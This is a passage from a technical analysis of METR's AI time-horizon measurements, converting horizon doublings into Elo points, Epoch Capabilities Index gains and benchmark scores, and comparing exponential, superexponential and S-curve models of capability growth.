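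Errors in the human times could also bend the upper end of the curve. Barry thinks most of the longest tasks probably take less time than METR estimated, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Such overestimates would make the curve look too flat at the top. Capping every task at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10 to 15%. Kwa and colleagues expected the opposite error, which would make the curve look too steep at the top. They averaged only successful human attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts at long tasks succeed, so the true times may be longer.

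Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising evenly with the logarithm of human time for longer tasks. METR's tasks are also self-contained, but Kwa points out that most human projects lasting months require collaboration, which could add difficulty that no 30-hour task includes.

This check matters now that horizons have reached about a working week. METR mostly estimated the human times for its newer, longer tasks, so a bend in the curve at those lengths could come from errors in the estimates rather than from the difficulty of the tasks.

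Going from a 30-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes about two and a half doublings. At 0.6 logits per doubling, a model would need to gain about 260 Elo points. If difficulty rose half as fast beyond 30 hours, it would need about 130 points, and if difficulty rose twice as fast, about 520.

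## Calculating the conversion constants

The last few examples assumed 0.6 logits per doubling. METR's equation gives the general value. When an AI model's horizon doubles from h to 2h, its logit of success on a task of length t rises from β(ln h − ln t) to β(ln 2h − ln t). The task length cancels from the difference, which leaves

logits per doubling = β ln 2 ≈ 0.693β

One logit is 173.7 Elo points, so

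Elo points per doubling = 173.7 × 0.693β ≈ 120β

A tenfold increase in the horizon is worth 400β points, because 400 Elo points correspond to odds of ten to one.

### From doublings to Elo points and back

These Elo points apply to contests between AI models and tasks, in which a model wins by completing the task. Each task also has a rating, which is 120β points higher for a two-hour task than for a one-hour task.

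Using METR's fitting code, Hilton got slopes of 0.71 to 1.13, which give 85 to 136 Elo points per doubling. Those slopes are probably a little too low because they predate METR's March 2026 correction, and much of their spread is noise. Barry's shared fit implies a β of about 0.84, which gives 101 Elo points, or 0.58 logits, per doubling. So 100 Elo points per doubling is a good round number for METR's tasks.

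The formula can be turned round to convert a rating gain ΔR into a multiple of the old horizon:

new horizon / old horizon = 2^(ΔR / 120β) = 10^(ΔR / 400β)

| Horizon slope β | Elo points per doubling | Horizon multiplier for 100 points | Horizon multiplier for 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 85 | 2.3 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 101 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 120 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 1.13 | 136 | 1.7 | 8 |

An error in β matters more for large gains because its effect on the horizon compounds with each doubling. If β is 10% too high, the number of Elo points per doubling is also 10% too high, so a given Elo gain converts to about 10% too few doublings. Hilton's 14 slopes have a standard deviation of 0.12, or 14% of their average. An error of that size changes the horizon by about 10% after a gain of 100 Elo points, but by a factor of about 1.5 after a gain of 400.

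The rating gain is usually uncertain as well. If the errors in the gain and the slope are independent, the percentage error in the number of doublings is the square root of the sum of their squared percentage errors. For example, a 20% error in the gain and a 14% error in the slope give an error of about 24% in the number of doublings.

The constant is larger if two AI models compete directly on the same tasks and a model wins when it alone succeeds. These contests require the slope among tasks of comparable difficulty, which is steeper. With the slopes of 1.5 and 0.73 from the earlier example of mixed tasks, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to 181 Elo points in direct contests on the same task, but 88 points against a random task of a given length. Dividing a rating gain from direct contests by 101 will probably overstate the growth in the horizon.

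### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The formula 120β uses nothing but METR's data, so it can't show how much accuracy on other benchmarks goes with a doubling. Finding that out requires AI models with both benchmark scores and horizons. The best-known attempt uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from this equation:

logit of expected score = α(C − D)

C is the AI model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model from item-response theory, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Epoch AI uses average scores because results on individual questions are often unavailable. The slope therefore depends partly on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, and it is shallower when they vary more.

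Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, without using release dates or computing power. An AI model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the unit and the zero point. The published uncertainty for every other AI model is relative to these two.

Two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 show the effect of the slope. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. An AI model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

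According to Epoch AI, a gain of about 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. Epoch AI's explanation of the index still gives this figure, although the method has since changed. In 2026 Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian statistical model. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The anchors are still 130 and 150, but refitting the statistical model can change every other AI model's score.

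We can check the 5-point figure against published growth rates. Epoch AI finds that the best AI models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. METR found that time horizons on its set of 228 tasks doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards, or 2.8 times a year. Dividing 14 by 2.8 gives 5.0 points per doubling. The periods differ, so the close agreement is partly luck. Using the doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's newer tasks would give 4.2 points.

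The 5-point figure is much less reliable for a single pair of AI models. METR's original horizons were 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Their ECIs are 141.80, 150.00 and 149.97. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with GPT-5 gives 6.7 ECI points per doubling, and comparing it with Claude Opus 4.5 gives 3.6. Using the average number of doublings in the two comparisons gives 4.7. The constant works reasonably well as an average, but it would have missed the twofold difference in horizon between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 because their ECIs are almost identical.

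If 5 ECI points equal one doubling of the time horizon, and one doubling adds 0.58 logits on METR tasks of any given length, each ECI point adds about 0.12 logits, or 20 Elo points. This slope is between those for WeirdML and ARC-AGI.

METR has its own index, MCI, and an appendix to its November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes how METR models it. An MCI point may not be the same size as an ECI point, so the 5-point figure and 120β should not be applied to MCI. Converting an MCI gain into doublings requires a constant fitted to AI models that have both an MCI score and a time horizon.

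### Predicting horizons from benchmark scores

The 5-point figure can be compared with a published regression. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method behind the ECI, which Ho et al. fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They used different units, with WinoGrande's difficulty set to 0 and its slope to 1. In these units, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

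They then took the AI models with METR horizons, chose about 60% at random, and fitted a straight line that predicts the logarithm of the horizon from capability. The result, with the horizon in minutes, was

horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Epoch AI's researchers kept the other 40% of the AI models for validation and report an R² of 0.85. One doubling of the time horizon takes ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.188, capability units. The two anchor models are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.188 units is about 4.5 ECI points. This is consistent with the 5-point figure but isn't independent evidence for it, because the researchers derived both from much the same benchmark scores and METR horizons.

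The 4.5-point constant should be used only to predict horizons from ECI, because that is what the model was fitted to do. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, the best-fit line depends on which one is being predicted. With an R² of 0.85, predicting ECI from horizons would give roughly 0.85 × 4.5, or 3.8, points per doubling. This lower figure should be used to estimate the likely ECI gain from a longer horizon, because a long measured horizon is partly good luck that won't carry over to the other benchmarks.

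Combining benchmarks predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks did. The logit of the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75. The median R² across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten AI models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon every time. This is surprising because its real software problems resemble METR's tasks more closely than GPQA's questions do. A benchmark on a similar subject is therefore not always a good basis for a conversion.

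A random 40% sample also tests only whether the line works for AI models similar to those in the fit, not for newer, stronger ones.

### Six percentage points per doubling

METR's tasks can also be scored like an ordinary benchmark, by the share of tasks an AI model completes. Lewis plotted this score against the logarithm of METR's published horizons and found a nearly straight line, with each doubling of the horizon adding about 6 percentage points.

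This number follows from the range of METR's task lengths. The shortest tasks take humans one second and the longest take 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the horizon extends it past another 1/16.7, or 6%, of the tasks. This is the earlier rule for evenly spread difficulties, with doublings in place of logits. The slope β makes almost no difference if the AI model nearly always completes the shortest tasks and almost never completes the longest.

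The 6-point figure therefore depends on METR's task set. If METR extended the set evenly to tasks of 2,000 hours, it would cover about 23 doublings, and each doubling would add only 4.4 points.

The condition about the longest tasks no longer holds for strong AI models. With a β of 0.84, an AI model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 5% of 30-hour tasks, and doubling the horizon adds 5.7 points. With a 12-hour horizon, it succeeds on 32% of them, and doubling the horizon adds at most about 4 points. Using 6 points per doubling here would understate the growth in the horizon by about a third.

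Lewis also found a bend in the line at a score of about 25%, where METR's task set switches from the one-step SWAA tasks to the longer HCAST tasks. Lewis thinks the set has slightly too few short tasks for an even spread, so each doubling adds fewer points below 25% than above it.

Taking the logits of these scores would understate the gain, as it would for any benchmark of mixed difficulty. A rise from 50% to 56% is 0.24 logits, or 42 Elo points, but the doubling of the time horizon that produces this rise is a gain of about 101 Elo points on tasks of any single length.

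### Converting the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lewis gives their METR horizons as 293 and 719 minutes. The ratio is 2.45, or 1.30 doublings.

With a β of 0.84, the gain in logits is 0.84 × ln 2.45, or 0.75. Multiplying by 173.7 gives 131 Elo points against METR's tasks. On eight-hour tasks, for example, the predicted success rate rises from 40% to 58%.

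The slope is a minor source of error. Using 0.71 or 1.13 instead changes the gain to 111 or 176 points. The uncertainty in the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 matters far more. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that horizon, which corresponds to a gain of 12 to 380 points if Claude Opus 4.5 stays at 293 minutes. The real uncertainty in the gain is smaller, because some errors cancel in the ratio of the two horizons. Barry's shared slope gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, which would reduce the gain to 78 points if the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 didn't change.

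Predicting scores on other benchmarks first requires converting the 1.30 doublings into ECI points. At 5 points per doubling, Claude Opus 4.6 should be 6.5 points ahead. Epoch AI's benchmark slopes then convert ECI into expected scores.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, predicted from its horizon | Claude Opus 4.6, based on its actual ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150.0 | 156.4 | 155.0 |
| Expected WeirdML score | 59% | 71% | 68% |
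| Expected ARC-AGI score | 72% | 91% | 88% |

The observed ECI gain was 5.0 points, so the prediction was about 30% too high. Epoch AI gives 90% intervals of 148.0 to 152.7 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 153.3 to 156.6 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the two errors are independent, the gain could be from about 2 to 8 points, a range that includes the prediction. The constant of 3.8 points per doubling, which is meant for this direction, predicts 4.9 points. This is closer to the observed gain, but with such a wide interval, a single pair of models cannot show that it is the better constant.

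The percentages in the last column come from Epoch AI's fitted curves, not from test results. The error in the horizon here changes the predicted accuracy by about three percentage points on both benchmarks. A model's real score can differ from the curve by more than that. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images.

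Adding the 0.75 logits directly to each benchmark's logit would be simpler, but it ignores the slopes. It predicts 75% on WeirdML, which is too high, and 85% on ARC-AGI, which is too low.

The regression by Ho and colleagues can run the conversion in the other direction, from ECI to time horizon. Restating the two ECIs in their units gives horizons of 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both predictions are far shorter than METR's figures of 4.9 and 12 hours, but their ratio is 2.2, fairly close to METR's 2.45, so most of the error is in the zero point.

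### Comparing the result with leaderboard gaps

Arena ratings are also in Elo-type points, but they come from people's votes, so there is no reason to assume that an Arena point means the same thing as a point in the 131-point figure calculated above. Three gaps from around mid-2026 illustrate the difference. The predictions below convert ECI gaps to Elo using 5 ECI points per doubling and 101 Elo points per doubling.

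| Pair of AI models | Arena leaderboard | ECI gap | Predicted Elo gap | Arena gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Text | 7.5 | 152 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-20b | Text | 18.2 | 367 | 188 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Code | 6.6 | 132 | 98 |

All three leaderboard gaps are smaller than predicted. The code gap is 26% too small, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and gpt-oss-20b is about half the prediction. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the text leaderboard is close to zero. Estimating horizon growth from that gap would make Claude Fable 5's horizon less than 1% longer than Claude Opus 4.6's, whereas the ECI gap implies that it is nearly three times as long. A leaderboard gap therefore can't replace a graded test in these formulas. The reasons have to do with what voters respond to.

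### Table of constants

The constants below apply to gains, not to absolute levels. The ones that involve horizons all come from METR's older task sets, which go up to 30 hours. They work with METR's published horizons, but not with horizons corrected for the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

| Conversion | Constant | Source and date | Tasks or benchmarks | Where it is valid |
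|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling of the 50% horizon to Elo points | 120β, or 101 with β = 0.84 | METR's equation, with β from Barry's shared fit for METR, March 2026 | METR's 228 tasks | Contests against random tasks of a given length, up to 30 hours; direct contests on the same tasks need a steeper slope |
| The same, with separate slopes | 85 to 136 Elo points | Hilton's slopes for 14 AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR's original 170 tasks | As a rough range of error for β |
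| One doubling to ECI points | About 5 | Epoch AI, at the launch of the ECI | METR's tasks and Epoch AI's benchmark collection | Averages over many AI models; single pairs can differ by 30% or more |
| ECI gain to doublings | About 4.5 points per doubling | Calculated from the regression by Ho and colleagues, 2025 | METR's original tasks and 38 benchmarks | Predicting horizons of AI models up to about the level of GPT-5 |
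| Doublings to ECI gain | About 3.8 points per doubling | Calculated from the same regression and its R² | The same | Predicting ECI from horizons, over the same range |
| One ECI point to the logit of a benchmark score | 0.08 for WeirdML, 0.21 for ARC-AGI | Epoch AI, 2026 | The named benchmark only | Scores well away from 0% and 100% |
| One doubling to raw score on METR's tasks | About 6 percentage points | Lewis, 2026 | METR's task set, from one second to 30 hours | Scores above 25% and horizons up to a few hours; about 4 points at a 12-hour horizon |

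## When steady gains in ability give exponential growth in time horizons

The time horizons of AI models can double every few months even if the models' ability, measured in logits, improves at a constant pace, because each doubling of the horizon corresponds to the same gain in logits. We can therefore convert a doubling time into a yearly gain in ability, provided that three conditions hold.

### The conditions and the proof

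Suppose the ability of the best AI models rises by a constant g logits per year. Suppose also that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, by β logits per unit, and that β is the same for every AI model. Then time horizons grow exponentially.

To prove this, write ability after T years as θ₀ + gT, and the difficulty of a task that takes a person time t as c + β ln t, where c is a constant. The 50% horizon h is the task length at which ability equals difficulty:

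θ₀ + gT = c + β ln h

ln h = (θ₀ − c)/β + (g/β)T

The logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line, which is what exponential growth means. The horizon has doubled once its logarithm has risen by ln 2, so

doubling time in years = β ln 2 / g

Exponential growth in time horizons doesn't prove that ability is growing steadily. Horizons would also grow exponentially if ability gains were slowing down and each doubling of task length added less difficulty than the last, as long as the two effects cancelled.

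### A doubling every 3.6 months, in logits and points

METR's November 2026 update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which means 3.33 doublings a year, or about a tenfold increase in time horizon. Each doubling corresponds to an ability gain of 0.693β logits, so the yearly gain is 2.3β logits, or about 400β Elo points. With β = 0.84, from Barry's shared fit, that is 1.9 logits or 337 points.

The best models on the Epoch Capabilities Index improve at a similar pace. They gain 14 points a year, which converts to 283 Elo points if each doubling of the time horizon takes 5 index points. That is about a sixth less than METR's figure implies. The agreement supports the estimated pace, but the two estimates aren't fully independent because the 5-point constant comes from METR's horizons.

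Arena's text leaderboard doesn't fit the predicted gain of 337 Elo points a year, or almost one point a day. About seven months after its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was only one point behind Claude Fable 5. Two AI models are too few to establish a trend, but an error in β can't explain a gap this small.

### If ability itself speeds up

The simplest way for horizons to grow faster than exponentially is for g to increase. Suppose AI models gain 1.9 logits in one year and 3.8 in the next. Their horizons grow tenfold in the first year and a hundredfold in the second, so after two years they are about 1,000 times as long, compared with 100 times if the gain had stayed at 1.9.

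There is some evidence that this has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has roughly doubled since October 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

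If g had doubled and nothing else had changed, the doubling time of horizons should have halved. Checking this requires a separate fit to AI models released since October 2025, because a straight line fitted across both periods would show only part of the change. There are few such models, and METR's older tasks were too easy for the strongest of them.

### If longer tasks add less difficulty

Time horizons can also grow faster than exponentially while ability rises steadily, if lengthening a task from one month to two adds less difficulty than lengthening it from one hour to two. This is plausible because someone who can manage a ten-day project probably has most of the skills for a twenty-day one, whereas a ten-minute task and a ten-hour task may need quite different skills.

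Suppose that the next doubling adds 0.58 logits of difficulty and each later one adds 10% less than the one before. If ability keeps rising at the same pace, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24, the third 2.92, and so on. The total time for n doublings is

3.6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

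| Months from now | Doublings, each taking 3.6 months | Doublings, each taking 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 17 |
| 35 | 9.7 | 34 |
| 36 | 10 | infinite |

Difficulty rises with task length only up to a ceiling, and an AI model whose ability is above that ceiling succeeds more than half the time on tasks of any length. All the future doublings of task length together add only 5.8 logits of difficulty, or about 1,000 Elo points. The AI models have gained that much ability by month 36, without any sudden jump in ability that month.

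The two columns are hard to tell apart at first. After a year they differ by half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4, and METR's intervals for single AI models are much wider than that. The date of the limit also depends heavily on how much shorter each doubling is assumed to be than the last. The limit comes after 18 months if each doubling takes 20% less time, and after 72 months if each takes 5% less.

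Doublings can also slow down if long projects bring in difficulties that short tasks lack, such as working with other people. Each doubling might then take 10% longer than the last, so that ten doublings would take 57 months instead of 36. On a much smaller scale, the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes also breaks this condition.

### Whether the horizon must become infinite

METR's researchers have argued that time horizons would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before anyone built an artificial general intelligence. If an AI system could do every task that expert humans can do, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon would be infinite, because its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length. Exponential growth cannot reach an infinite horizon in a finite time.

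This is a point about definitions, and it gives no date. It also assumes that expert humans can do tasks of any length, which is doubtful when human times come only from successful attempts. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, but it would be odd to call the proof a seven-year task for mathematicians, since most would have failed however long they tried. An AI system that succeeded at half of such tasks might already be better than any human, even though its time horizon would still be finite.

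The argument is a good reason not to put much weight on an exponential extended to horizons of decades, but it doesn't justify making a forecast earlier. Someone who expected human-level AI once horizons reached a year, for example, would now be adding a further requirement.

### If the slope changes

While β stays constant, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is fixed, so both have the same doubling time. If AI models become more consistent and β rises, the 80% horizon grows faster than the 50% horizon. If β falls, the 80% horizon grows more slowly.

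Suppose the 50% horizon grows tenfold in a year from a starting β of 0.84.

| β at the end of the year | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Growth of the 80% horizon | Doubling time of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.2 | 7 times | 4.2 months |
| 0.84 | 5.2 | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 13 times | 3.2 months |

Anyone who reports a doubling time while β is changing has to give the success rate that goes with it.

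According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which suggests that β hasn't drifted much. This comparison is informative only if the fit gives each AI model its own slope, because a shared slope makes the two trends identical regardless of the data.

### Horizons relative to human success

Humans fail at long tasks too, so a fixed 50% success rate may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI models with the people who attempted METR's tasks. The human-relative horizon is the task length up to which an AI model succeeds more often than those people did.

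This is the length at which two logistic curves cross. Call the AI model's horizon and slope h and β, and those of the human curve h_p and β_p. At the crossing point H, both have the same logit of success:

β(ln h − ln H) = β_p(ln h_p − ln H)

Solving for H gives

ln H = (β ln h − β_p ln h_p) / (β − β_p)

The human curve in METR's original data has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.56, so human success falls more slowly with task length than an AI model's usually does. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes. With a slope of 0.84, its curve crosses the human curve at about 4.5 hours, so it did better than METR's testers on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones.

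The denominator is the difference between the slopes. As that shrinks to zero, H runs to infinity, provided that the AI model is still ahead where the curves have the same slope. For an AI model with a 50% horizon of four hours:

| The AI model's slope | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 12.5 hours |
| 0.84 | 24 hours |
| 0.70 | 144 hours |
| 0.60 | 1.1 million hours |
| 0.56 | infinite |

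The AI model in the last row still fails half of all four-hour tasks and most 40-hour ones, but the human testers fail more often at every length. AI models lower in the table are less reliable on short tasks than those higher up, so a flatter curve gives a longer human-relative horizon even when it is flatter because the model fails easy tasks.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. It argues that human-relative horizons will reach infinity on a definite date because AI slopes are approaching the human one. But most of the faster growth needs no change in slope. With slopes fixed at 0.84 and 0.56, the formula gives a ln H that rises β/(β − β_p) = 3 times as fast as ln h. If 50% horizons double every 6.8 months, human-relative horizons then double every 2.3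 months, which is still exponential growth.

The case for an infinite horizon depends on a trend in the slopes, and that trend is weak. The post describes it as noisy, with an R² of about 0.3 among OpenAI's models, and a commenter pointed out that the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons does not consistently rise or fall from one AI model to the next. A statistical comparison in the post strongly favours a curve that reaches infinity, but the post acknowledges that the result depends on which AI models are included.

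Claude Opus 4.5 shows how fragile the human-relative horizon is. Its fitted slope was within about 5% of the human one, which put its horizon at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. Under the post's alternative assumption that better-motivated people would succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that the human curve gives, the horizon dropped to 35.9 minutes. Keeping METR's human curve but giving Claude Opus 4.5 the shared slope of 0.84 yields 42 hours. A number this sensitive to assumptions is not a sound basis for calculating Elo points. It is still useful to ask whether an AI model beats people on tasks of a given length, and comparing their success rates at that length answers this directly.

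### METR's successive doubling times

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizons of leading AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. In early 2026, METR repeated the calculation with its enlarged set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1.

| Task set | AI models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
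|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6 times |
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| Original, 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | not given | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | not given | 17 times |

On either set, growth is faster when the starting date is later. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports the same pattern in the original data, with doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Part of the speed-up around 2024 may be artificial.

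Changing the tasks affected the doubling time almost as much as changing the starting date. For the trend from 2023 onwards, the new set of tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

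In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, which falls between the two Time Horizon 1.1 estimates of 89 and 131 days. Because the new set includes much longer tasks, comparing these figures doesn't show whether growth has slowed or sped up. The new result does rule out a return to the old pace of doubling every seven months. At that pace, the time horizon would have grown from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours in November 2025 to about 16 hours a year later. In January 2026, Cotra allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading AI models had passed that too by November, though on different tasks.

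The exponential trend also applies only to work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, as part of the update, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful.

### Four trajectories that fit equally well

A constant doubling time assumes that ability rises in a straight line over time. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss also tested ability that accelerates as a quadratic, follows a power of time, or levels off at a ceiling. All four models keep task difficulty linear in the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, with a constant slope, so they differ only in the path of ability.

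Moss fitted all four to the Time Horizon 1.1 results, up to GPT-5.2. They predicted left-out data almost equally well, so Moss could not choose between them, but their forecasts differed widely.

| Path of ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power of time | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
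| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for a horizon of one month and two and a half years apart for a horizon of 125 years. Moss notes that these intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. The estimate of that date stayed almost the same as in Moss's starting assumptions, so the data contained practically no information about it.

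Kwa replied that METR has results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older AI models, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but all of them fitted poorly around a kink at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The straight-line fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's later figure of 3.6 months is just below that interval. If anything, this favours the accelerating curves, but a new set of tasks could easily explain so small a difference. The later figure is stronger evidence against any ceiling close to the level of the AI models of late 2025.

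### An S-curve that levelled off too early

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a plateau was as plausible as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve directly to the time horizons of 15 leading AI models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025.

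An S-curve of this kind reaches exactly half its final height at the inflection point, so the fit implies a ceiling of twice the horizon at that point. METR's horizons were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the implied ceiling was about three and a half hours.

AI models exceeded the ceiling of three and a half hours almost at once. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, though its interval included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling. By November 2026 the best horizons were in the tens of hours.

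The curve looked good because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising the squared error in minutes. Predicting 30 seconds for an AI model with a horizon of 3 seconds is wrong by a factor of ten but adds only 0.2 to the total, whereas missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by a tenth adds about 300. The fit therefore depended almost entirely on the last few AI models, whose horizons happened to lie close to a straight line. METR rejects S-curves for a related reason. Their early part is nearly exponential, so when growth hasn't visibly slowed, tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

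Ge and colleagues also proposed a version in which a horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. They put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. This version's forecast stayed close to METR's trend of doubling every seven months until July 2026, then fell below it. The forecast was too low even before the predicted plateau. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of only about six hours by July 2026, half of what Claude Opus 4.6 had reached in February.

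Although the fit failed, the underlying idea still holds up: each technique may run out, and growth continues only if new ones arrive in time. Ge and colleagues prove that a series of evenly spaced S-curves, multiplied together, grows for a long time before it levels off. In their proof, though, growth slows each time a technique runs out, so doubling times should lengthen, whereas METR's have shortened. They presented their curves as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and Moss's four shapes confirm that the curves were plausible given the data they had.

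### Whether log-spaced tasks build in the exponential

*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection, that the trend is almost tautological because METR's method would have produced an exponential whatever AI models did. It recovers the same straight line on a logarithmic scale from only each AI model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, assuming a β of 0.7 for every model, so which tasks a model solved made hardly any difference.

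A METR staff member replied that the logistic curve isn't responsible for the exponential growth, since a quite different curve that fits badly also produces it. The staff member instead attributed the growth to METR's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the AI models' raw scores on those tasks rising at a roughly constant rate.

METR chose how to space the tasks, but the constant rate at which new AI models solve them is a fact about the models. With log-spaced tasks, each doubling of the horizon adds about 6 percentage points to the score, so a gain of 20 points a year makes the horizon about 10 times longer each year. If the yearly gains had been 20 points, then 10, then 5, the horizon would have grown by factors of 10, 3.2 and 1.8, and METR's plot would have shown the slowdown.

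Spacing a benchmark's task lengths logarithmically doesn't cause the exponential growth in time horizons. Imagine 32 tasks that take people 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 32 hours, and AI models that solve every task up to their horizon and none longer. Models with horizons of 4, 8 and 16 hours would solve 4, 8 and 16 tasks, so the horizon and the raw score both double from one model to the next. Logarithmic spacing would change only the score, which would rise in equal steps instead of doubling.

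The post comes to accept that the choice of curve hardly matters and asks what would have broken the trend, suggesting several months in which AI models made no progress. This is the right test, but METR mostly adds AI models that it expects to advance the frontier, so a stall might first appear on its plot as a gap between points rather than a row of points at the same height.

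## Setting the zero point from a rating pool or from human times

Matching a rating to a time horizon, for example 1500 to ten hours, requires a zero point, but converting a growth rate doesn't. Contests between AI models can't set the zero point, but human working times can, with a good deal of error.

### Ratings depend on the pool

Adding the same number of points to every Elo rating in a pool doesn't change any predictions, so whoever runs the pool has to choose the zero point. The United States Chess Federation, for instance, originally aimed to put the average club player at 1500.

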